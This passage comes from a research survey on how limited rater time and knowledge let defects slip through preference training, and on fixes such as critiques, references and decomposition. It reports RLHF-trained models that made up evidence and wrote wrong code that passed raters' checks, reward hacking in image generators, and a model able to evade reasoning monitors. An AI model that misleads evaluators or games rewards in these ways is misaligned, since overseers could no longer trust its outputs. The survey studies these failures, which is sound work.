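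The hourly rate is an assumption. Chang and colleagues paid each annotator $50 for 75 pairs, or $40 an hour at the suggested pace, but a lawyer or security engineer might charge several times as much. Many comparisons would also take much less than an hour, for example when one agent crashes at the start. But a developer who always stops at the first obvious difference will collect few judgments of the errors that take an hour to find. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives the high cost of human evaluation as the reason many researchers have turned to AI judges, and some developers train reward models to score whole trajectories.

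### Narrower questions

Another way to save time is to ask raters to judge less. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that book rides for simulated users in Chinese. A panel of three AI judges first picked out the successful runs. Human annotators then compared two successful runs at the same task and chose the one with fewer avoidable detours, such as repeated searches or questions the user had already answered. They had the full transcripts and the grading criteria, could declare a tie, and were told to ignore tone and politeness.

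A second annotator also judged 40 of the pairs. In 17 of them, the runs differed in how many messages the agent had sent to the user, and the two annotators agreed every time. In the other 23, the runs differed only in tool calls, and the annotators agreed on 18 (78.3%). The samples are small, and if the kind of difference had no effect on agreement, all five disagreements would still fall among the tool-call pairs about 5% of the time.

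A plausible reason for the gap is that a repeated question is easy to recognize as a waste of the user's time, while the value of a tool call depends on what the agent needed to know or do at that point. In one run, the user twice told the agent to handle the matter itself, and the agent still asked for the same address three times. A tool call that sets the passenger's driver preference again after the agent changes the order seems repetitive, but the change may have made it necessary.

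The number of tool calls doesn't predict which run people prefer. In 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls and had a clear winner, annotators preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 and the one with more calls in the other 11.

Han and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 320 of the annotators' choices, using only the numbers of extra messages and extra tool calls. The model penalized an extra message about twice as heavily as an extra tool call. On new tasks, it correctly predicted 90.6% of choices between runs that differed in messages. Its accuracy on these choices was 100% when the gap was more than three messages and 58% when it was smaller. When only tool calls differed, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. If a developer used the model's score as a reward, the agent would lose points for every extra tool call, including checks that protect the user.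 Han and colleagues warn that an efficiency score could also discourage useful clarification.

Precise questions about other qualities can also produce high agreement. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people with experience in agent safety judged 216 trajectories against a safety criterion written for each case, and gave the same verdict on 210. In Han and colleagues' study, a person checked the AI panel's verdicts on 75 runs against the grading criteria, the user's original request and the final state of the booking system, and agreed with the panel on 90.7% of the runs. The annotators in both studies knew what to look for, and in the second they could see whether the booking existed without trusting the agent's last message.

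But someone has to think of the right questions in advance. A rater who is counting detours has no reason to report that the quicker agent gave the passenger's home address to the wrong driver.

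## What gets worse in models trained on judgments that miss defects?

Studies of raters can show which defects people miss, but not whether training on their judgments makes models worse. To find out, researchers have to measure a model's true quality and its rated quality before and after training. The most direct experiment of this kind is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Training made the models more convincing to raters but hardly more accurate. The models had only about 7 billion parameters each, and a later team found serious problems in the setup.

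### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures true quality, or whether an output is correct. The human reward measures rated quality, or whether a rater with limited time thinks the output is correct. The training reward is the reward score, the automatic score used in training.

The experiment used two tasks with trusted answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and writes an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answers. In APPS, the collection of programming problems, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem (34 on average).

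For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of 8,525 arguments and a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of the Chatbot Arena website.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). The correlation between raters' verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

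After reinforcement learning, 35 experienced readers judged the QuALITY answers and 10 students judged the programs. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for better verdicts. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage on screen. An average passage has about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so at an ordinary reading speed they could read about a fifth of it. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote.

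| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Raters did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward.

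Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. Raters didn't become lazier either, since readers used the full three minutes for both models and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs, depending on the setup. The increase in the error rate for programs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) because few students took part.

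### What the models learned to do

Both the original and the trained QuALITY models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more believable. After reading an argument with made-up figures about open-access publishing, one rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. Before training, the model sometimes argued for answer A and then switched to B halfway through, which made the mistake easy to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler.

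The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that still passed the three to five tests a rater typically tried. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. But the original program failed the first test a rater wrote, and the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote. The trained model also split its code into fewer functions and used more tangled logic, so raters found the code harder to follow and relied more on their tests. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

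Wen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, so the examples don't show how common each trick was. But counts of functions and a standard measure of code complexity support the claim that the wrong programs became harder to read.

A control experiment suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. When Wen and colleagues trained on the oracle reward, correctness rose and the false positive rate increased far less. On QuALITY, the increase was smaller partly because the oracle reward covered only the choice of answer. The arguments stayed unconvincing and led raters to answer "unsure", which counted as not approving.

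### Where the training signal came from

The raters with a time limit only tested the finished models, so none of their verdicts were used in training. Raters' habits inspired the rule for programs, but it contained no human judgments. The task-specific reward model was trained on human verdicts from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where the raters had no time limit but had a different handicap.

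Khan and colleagues showed judges only arguments about the story, not the story itself, with marks showing which quotations appeared in the text. When a single AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, human judges still chose correctly 78% of the time.

The people who provided the labels therefore had plenty of time but no access to the story, while those in the final test had the story but only three minutes. The experiment shows that outputs which scored highly on a crude reward also convinced people whose judgments had not been used to train that reward. It doesn't test whether a model trained on one group's oversights misleads that same group. In one respect its test is harder, because the model could easily have learned tricks that work only on the reward.

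Khan and colleagues found a similar effect without training. They generated up to 16 versions of an adviser's argument and used a model to select the most persuasive. When a single adviser addressed an AI judge that could not see the story, more persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate, because selection helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive arguments when two advisers argued opposite sides.

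### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' code but instead criticized it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that neither QuALITY reward model received the story during training. The task-specific one also lacked the marks on quotations that Khan and colleagues' judges had relied on. Without either, it could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them.

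The model in training had almost as little information. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full text. When they reran the original code with the general reward, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time and wrote an argument for it.

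They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (their appendix gives 36% and 70%). When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain. The earlier fall in accuracy seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts.

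Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people who evaluate models often can't check long documents. This is a fair defense of the reward model, which resembles a rater who never opens the source. It is a weaker defense of shortening the stories, because a chatbot that answers questions about a document normally has the document. A model without the full text can earn more reward only by sounding convincing. The QuALITY results are good evidence that training can make an uninformed model more persuasive, but the effect is probably smaller in ordinary RLHF.

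The programming results are more reliable, since the rule resembled what raters did and the model received most problems in full. But Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable code even if no rater had looked at it. They did not rerun this experiment or the one with the task-specific reward.

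They also used no human raters, so they can't say whether the errors their more accurate model still made were more convincing. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that products trained on users' reactions have already done so. But they question how much this happens when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model and give both all the information they need. One copy would be trained on judgments from raters who had three minutes for each, and the other on judgments from raters who had an hour. If the first copy made more errors that only the raters with an hour could find, the likely cause would be the other raters' lack of time.

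### Reward-model failure and label failure

In the experiments on QuALITY and APPS, people approved outputs that were wrong. Training can also produce outputs that no rater would approve, because a reward model learns from a limited set of examples and may give a high score to something unlike any of them. This is a reward-model failure: the score no longer predicts how people would rate the output. In a label failure, the reward model predicts the ratings correctly, but the raters have missed a defect.

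Developers can confuse a failure of the reward model with a failure of the labels, because the reward rises and true quality falls in both. One way to tell them apart is to show the trained model's outputs to new raters who have the same time and tools as the original ones. If the new raters reject outputs with high scores, the reward model has failed, and adding their verdicts to its training data should help. If they approve the outputs and a thorough inspection then finds a defect, the labels have failed, and more ratings of the same kind won't help.

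In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, a 48% increase. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). We can't tell from satisfaction scores whether an evaluator overlooked the weasel words or noticed them and didn't mind.

### Oversaturated pictures and uninvited people

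The clearest examples of reward-model failure come from image generators. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training against the reward model HPSv2 made pictures oversaturated, while training against another, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark. The scores kept rising as the pictures got worse. A blind spot shared by all raters is an unlikely explanation, because viewers can see either problem at a glance and the two reward models pushed the pictures in different directions.

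People comparing ordinary pictures may well prefer slightly more vivid colors. A reward model could learn from this that more vivid colors are always better, because raters never saw extremely vivid pictures and so never rejected them.

Wang and colleagues show how training can magnify such a small bias. In the method they study, GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt and the reward model scores each of them. The strength of the push towards or away from an image is its advantage:

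advantage = (the image's score − the group's average) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

If four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give the same advantages, although the differences are a hundred times larger. So if four images are equally good but the reward model scores bright colors slightly higher, training pushes towards the brightest one as strongly as it would towards a much better picture. The same arithmetic would magnify a small bias from the raters.

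Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They report that this substantially reduces the problem, and attribute the improvement partly to win rates being more spread out than scores. The wider spread can't fully explain the improvement, because if the four images have a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the formula turns these into the same four advantages as before. They also argue, more convincingly, that comparing two similar images directly is more reliable than scoring each one alone, so the order is more often right.

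Another visible failure is adding things the prompt didn't ask for. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator for 500 steps against HPSv3, the reward model built from choices that took raters only seconds. Given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the trained generator added a person, which anyone who had read the prompt would notice, yet the picture got a high score. Kao and colleagues say standard reward models tend to overvalue bright lighting, sharp detail and compositions centered on people. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such additions occur.

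### Broken objects are harder to classify

Distorted rackets and duplicated limbs could come from either kind of failure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tested reward models on 202 pairs of images. In each pair, people had judged one image free of such flaws and the other flawed.

| Reward model | Scored the clean image higher | Tie | Scored the flawed image higher |
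|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |

HPS, which learned from human preferences, did little better than chance on these pairs. The people who labeled the pairs could see the flaws, but they were looking for them. The people whose choices trained HPS may have missed similar flaws, or seen them and chosen the prettier image anyway. To find out, researchers would have to check how often raters picked the clean image in the original comparisons. If they usually did, HPS failed to learn from good labels; otherwise, the labels were part of the problem.

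These flaws can also appear without rater blindness. The same study trained a generator, Janus-Pro, with several rewards, and the structural flaws appeared with all of them. One reward came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are in the picture. A detector can recognize a tennis racket even if it is bent, so this reward didn't train the generator to straighten it.

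### Testing more capable models

Safety tests of more capable models don't show which defects raters missed when they judged outputs for training, or whether missing them affected the models. For example, in a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning when told to do so, but that it was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

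If raters read only an agent's final report and prefer reports without problems, training could teach the agent to leave out obstacles, such as a missing file that blocked its work. This would be a case of deceptive inflation. A developer could test for it by training one copy of a model on ratings from people who see only the final report and another on ratings from people who also see the tool results. If the first copy left out more obstacles, what its raters saw would be part of the explanation.

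### What preference training improves

Preference training often improves the qualities that raters can judge, and sometimes others too. MusicRL's listeners preferred the trained music generator in 74% of the comparisons where they stated a preference. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model based on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points, even though nobody had rated those answers for correctness. The reward model could check an argument against the story, so answering correctly became an easier way to score well than bluffing.

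Image generators improve too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports the scores in the table, which compares Janus-Pro's results on WISE, a benchmark for image generators, before and after training with HPS.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | 0.379 | 0.612 | 61% |
| Realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | 27% |
| Consistency with the prompt | 0.242 | 0.296 | 22% |

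All three scores rose, although the trained generator also produced oversaturated colors and distorted objects. The largest gain was in aesthetic quality, which people can judge in a second or two. Adding a separate reward for images without structural flaws raised realism further, to 0.576, but lowered aesthetic quality to 0.547. Training the generator only to make attractive images had evidently left them less realistic than they could have been.

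Some of the changes that misled Wen and colleagues' raters, such as removing contradictions from an argument or stopping a program from reading past the end of a list, would also improve a correct output. But raters had been using contradictions and careless bugs as signs that an output was wrong. Once training removed those signs from wrong outputs too, raters had less evidence that those outputs were wrong.

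Whether raters accept more wrong answers overall depends on how much accuracy improves. With the general reward, the false positive rate on QuALITY rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. If half of the answers are wrong both before and after training, raters accept a wrong answer in 23% of all cases before and 35% after. If the false positive rate rises by the same amount but accuracy improves from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected experiment, that share falls from 24% to 20%, even though raters catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

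## Which changes to the rating task help people see more?

A change to the rating task helps only if it fits the reason raters miss a defect. Someone who has never seen the Brandenburg Gate can't tell whether a picture of it is accurate, and a photograph of the gate will help them more than ten extra minutes, which won't help at all. A rater who has three minutes to judge a 5,000-word report is short of time, and a photograph doesn't fix that.

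### Marking flaws and supplying references

Raters often give a whole image one score, even when the flaw is in one corner. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with tasks designed for particular kinds of flaw. Six professional annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images from the same three generators under every method. Each comparison used 30 prompts.

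For visual artifacts, such as distorted hands, annotators either scored the image from 1 to 5 or painted over the artifacts with a digital brush, and software calculated the painted share of the image. For text inside images, they judged the whole text as right or wrong, scored it from 1 to 5, or judged each word separately and marked any extra words. Suppose a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" but reads "OPEN 24 24 HUORS". Two of the three words are right and one is extra, so the word-by-word score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

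The last comparison covered landmarks, artistic styles, and named characters and products. Annotators answered yes, no or unsure, with or without three reference images that software had retrieved. They also rated similarity to the references on a scale.

| Judged | Method | Krippendorff's alpha (95% confidence interval) | Large disagreements | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) | 62.2% | – |
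| Artifacts | Brush | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) | 0% | – |
| Text | Right or wrong | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) | 28.75% | – |
| Text | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 18.75% | – |
| Text | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) | 3.9% | – |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes or no | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) | – | 63% |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes or no, with references | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) | – | 2.5% |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Similarity scale, with references | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) | – | Low |

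The fall in "unsure" answers is good evidence that annotators lacked knowledge and that the reference images supplied it, but it doesn't show that their new answers were right. Agreement rose only modestly, and if the software retrieves a picture of the wrong building, it will mislead every annotator in the same way.

For text, most of the gain came from replacing the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale. The word-by-word method added less, but it requires annotators to judge every word and records which ones are wrong.

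The brush results look better than they are. A disagreement counts as large when two annotators' scores for an image differ by at least 40% of the scale. With the brush, the areas they paint would have to differ by at least 40% of the image. In a later test of four generators, annotators painted only about 0.2% to 0.5% of the image on average, so a 0% rate of large disagreements is almost automatic.

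A few images with large artifacts can also largely determine alpha. Suppose two annotators judge ten images. In nine of them, one annotator paints a mangled hand covering 0.5% of the picture and the other paints nothing. In the tenth, both paint the same 20%. They disagree on nine of the ten images about whether there is a flaw, yet the version of alpha for numerical scores is above 0.99. The brush's wide confidence interval would be consistent with a few images having this much influence.

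Eldesokey and colleagues measured agreement, which can rise without raters finding more defects. They didn't plant flaws and count how many the raters found under each method. Asking raters to paint every artifact might still help them find more, because they have to search the whole picture. The marks are also useful in training. Liang and colleagues' reward model learned to judge plausibility from them. But raters can't paint something that isn't there, such as a dog's missing leg, and Eldesokey and colleagues list missing objects and parts as an unsolved problem.

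### Judging long outputs in parts

When an output is too long to inspect, raters can judge it in pieces. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words and would each take about seven hours to read. Software cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

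Raters compared two summaries of the same text, judging them only against what the model had received at that step, either a passage of the book or a series of earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

For the final test, people read 40 new books in full and rated the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from step to step.

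Some of those errors arise because the meaning of one part depends on another. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A rater with the same passage could easily accept that. At the next step, a rater who saw only the summaries might even penalize a combined summary that left out the proposal. Decomposition can also lose a clue that matters only at the end of a mystery, or a resentment that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

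The same would happen with the travel agents that mistook a nightly rate for the price of the whole stay. A rater given only the later steps would see correct arithmetic based on the wrong price. A developer could add a separate check that details such as prices, names and the color of a character's coat match across parts, but someone would have to anticipate which details to check.

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yan and Lipton work out when feedback on parts is enough. In their model, an output has H_h parts of H_l steps each, and a rater can reliably judge at most max(H_h, H_l) steps at once. If an essay has 10 arguments of 200 words each, the rater can judge 200 of the essay's 2,000 words at a time. One policy chooses the arguments and others write them out.

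The writer of each part earns the ordinary reward for that part, plus a bonus κ for reaching the goal, such as completing the argument. Each step earns at most 1 point, so the whole output earns at most H_h × H_l points. Yan and Lipton set κ to at least twice that maximum so that a writer can never make up for an unfinished argument with elegant prose.

If raters give numerical scores, feedback on the parts is enough, and the shortfalls of the parts add up instead of multiplying. If raters only make comparisons, as in most preference learning, feedback on the parts may not be enough. For example, comparing two versions of an argument about cost, then two versions of an argument about fairness, won't show whether the essay should be about cost or fairness. Raters may also have to compare outlines.

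A rater can judge an outline by how well the model currently writes each argument, or imagine that it writes them all perfectly. Imagining perfection takes less effort but slows learning. To halve the part of the error that depends on comparisons of parts, the developer then needs about 16 times as many of those comparisons, instead of 4 times as many.

These theorems depend on strong conditions. Someone has to supply a good division into goals, every goal must be reachable, and the trained model can only be as good as that division allows. The size limit also counts only the new part. A rater may need to read the previous 1,800 words to see that the last argument contradicts the first, but the theory assumes the rater can judge the last argument reliably.

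### Showing raters an AI's criticisms

Raters who lack time or knowledge may still be able to check a specific complaint, which is usually easier than finding the flaw themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave raters unlimited time to list the flaws in summaries of passages. Some raters also saw eight criticisms written by a model.

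Some of the summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that their writers had included deliberately. Raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summaries' writers considered valid 71% of the criticisms from raters with help and 73% of those from raters without it. Because raters with help made more criticisms, the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

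An improvement of this size could matter in training. In the invented example of a polished output B with a hidden defect, raising the notice rate from 27% to 45% would lower B's score from about level with A's to 0.3 points below it, though the true gap is 1.5 points. But Saunders and colleagues measured how well people find flaws, not how well they choose between two outputs. They first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

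In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, caught substantially fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

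CriticGPT also reported more trivial or nonexistent problems than people did. Some contractors started with its criticisms and could cut or add to them. Compared with contractors working alone, they wrote more comprehensive reviews but included more false or trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. Longer lists of criticisms included more real bugs but also more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training.

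They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, contractors who saw the criticism agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When second raters judged "flawless" answers without criticisms, they rated only 6% substantially lower. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. A convincing false alarm could also have lowered some ratings.

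The code in these tests was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. They also didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code. They warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own, which would end up in the labels.

### Trusting the help too much

More recent results are mixed. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer difficult questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

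In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and one group had research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results. They concluded that people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

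In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts more accurately with help from an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. A rating tool built on this finding would show the passage that bears on a claim and leave the conclusion to the rater.

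In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. No group rated twice without the AI, so a second look may account for some of the gain. The reference scores also took the AI's comments into account. When the references were based only on the experts' blind ratings, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

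AI assistance can supply knowledge that raters lack. In one case, a video on cell division wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake.

Dong and colleagues also planted 26 errors of at least two points in the AI's scores. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted. Experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time, and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. Only about 4% of their ratings moved towards the false scores, so experts who failed to object to a false score evidently didn't usually copy it.

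The experts also agreed more after seeing the AI's comments, with alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as evidence that the AI helped, but people who read the same comments may agree because they picked up the same mistakes. In a small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who judged a paper based on one AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

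Raters may also assume that nothing is wrong when an AI flags nothing. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people judged medical images with AI help. On the 27 images with an unambiguous answer, they wrongly followed the AI in 7.8% of trials, and in all of those trials the AI had missed a real abnormality. According to the study, this one-sided pattern is specific to one of its strategies. Still, a code reviewer given a list of two bugs could similarly stop looking for a third. Developers can guard against this by having raters record their own verdict first, as Dong and colleagues did, but this takes extra time.

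### Rating after the consequences are known

Raters can't see a consequence that hasn't happened yet, however much time or expertise they have. Suppose a customer asks a shopping chatbot for a laptop with an HDMI port, and the chatbot recommends one without it. If the customer rates the conversation immediately, the chatbot gets credit for a confident answer.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome of a chatbot's advice before asking for feedback. A person or an AI model plays the customer and acts on the advice, a second model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then rates the conversation knowing the result. The paper reports training several open-source chatbots this way and compares the method with immediate feedback.

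Showing raters the consequences of a response addresses the failure in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, where raters have to guess what a bare log leaves out. A rater who waits until the user tries to run a program on the graphics card learns whether CUDA works. But the rater sees only the consequences that occur before the rating, and a security hole may not cause harm by then. Simulating the consequences is quicker, but if the simulating model also wrongly treats the laptop as having an HDMI port, the simulation will confirm the chatbot's mistake.

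### Making outputs easier to check

Developers can also change the outputs instead of the raters' tools. Recchia and colleagues list prover–verifier games as a proposed oversight method. A prover model learns to write solutions, and a verifier model learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. If the verifier is weak, training favors solutions that spell out steps it can follow.

The training has to include wrong solutions whose errors are known, so that the verifier learns to reject them. Otherwise the first model could earn its reward by sounding convincing, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

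Wu and colleagues used a simpler way to make their book summaries checkable. They kept the summaries from every step, so a person who doubted an isolated fact could trace it back to the original text. A developer could similarly require a chatbot to attach the supporting passage to each claim. The rater would not have to search for the passage, but would still have to decide whether it supports the claim. The attached passages also would not help the rater notice facts that the chatbot left out.

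### A few careful judgments or many quick ones

Careful inspection takes time, so a developer with a fixed budget gets fewer judgments. Suppose the developer can pay for 1,000 hours of rating, and 1% of comparisons are like the one between A and B, where B is more polished but has a serious defect. The rates at which raters notice the defect in the table are invented, and the other figures follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

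| Time per comparison | Total comparisons | Comparisons with the defect | Raters who notice it | Choices that go to B | Chance that A wins most of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20,000 | 200 | 10% | 58% | 1% |
| 15 minutes | 4,000 | 40 | 50% | 40% | 86% |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 27% | 90% |

The quick judgments almost certainly favor the defective output. The hour-long judgments usually get the ranking right, but they do only slightly better than the 15-minute ones and provide a quarter as many examples. If the defect occurred in only one comparison in a thousand, the hour-long judgments would include about one example of it, with a 37% chance of none.

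Quick judgments are better for qualities that everyone notices in three minutes, such as tone, because raters can make more of them. Collecting twenty times as many comparisons makes the measurement of a preference about 4.5 times as precise.

The developer could therefore split the budget into 900 hours for quick judgments and 100 for careful ones, enough for 18,000 quick comparisons and 100 careful ones. The defect will appear in about 180 of the quick comparisons and one of the careful ones, so if the developer pools them with equal weight, the careful one will have almost no effect. Giving the careful judgments extra weight, or using them separately to correct the reward model, would be more useful.

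The best split also depends on how much a model can learn from each judgment. Shlegeris suggests in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that if larger models need fewer examples, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

Ye and Benton (2026) tested a version of this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, with an AI model in place of the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote detailed assessments of short stories by a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. A grader based on Qwen3-8B learned to imitate these assessments and supplied the reward for training. Ye and Benton regularly collected new assessments because the story-writing model learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

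This achieved about 80% of the improvement from having the expert grade everything, with as few as one-twentieth of the expert judgments. Achieving the full improvement still took a third of them. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments, the method achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the expert judgments.

Graders that learned only from the expert's scores were much easier for the story writer to exploit than graders that also learned from the expert's written explanations. An expert's time may therefore be more useful if the developer keeps the reasoning as well as the choice between A and B. But Ye and Benton measured success by the expert model's scores, so a defect that the expert consistently overlooked would not have counted against the trained model.

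## Can AI judges and automated tests inspect what people cannot?

An AI judge can read every step of a 200-step run in seconds, so it shouldn't miss much for lack of time. But it may still fail to see a small detail or understand a specialized one, and developers need to know how often. They usually check by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's, but this works only for outputs that people can inspect, where an AI judge is least needed.

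Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs have a hidden defect, and people notice it in 30 of them. A judge that finds all 100 defects disagrees with people about 70 outputs, so it agrees with their labels on 93% of outputs. A judge that misses the same 70 defects as people agrees on 100%. A developer who chose between the judges by agreement with people would pick the worse one, and a developer who trained a judge on those labels would teach it to accept the defects that people missed.

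If people can't supply a trusted answer, researchers need another way to tell whether the judge is right. They have tried giving people more time, having people check only what the judge reports, and checking whether several models agree.

### Careful labels for agents' work

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI judges of computer-using agents on 1,019 runs collected from websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators read each run in full, including every screenshot, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labeling took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run, so each annotator spent at most about 16 minutes on an average run. Some runs had 100 steps. If all three annotators missed the same error, their verdict stood, so even these labels may miss some defects.

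The researchers tested 27 judges on all the runs, and separately on 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. The table shows some of the results.

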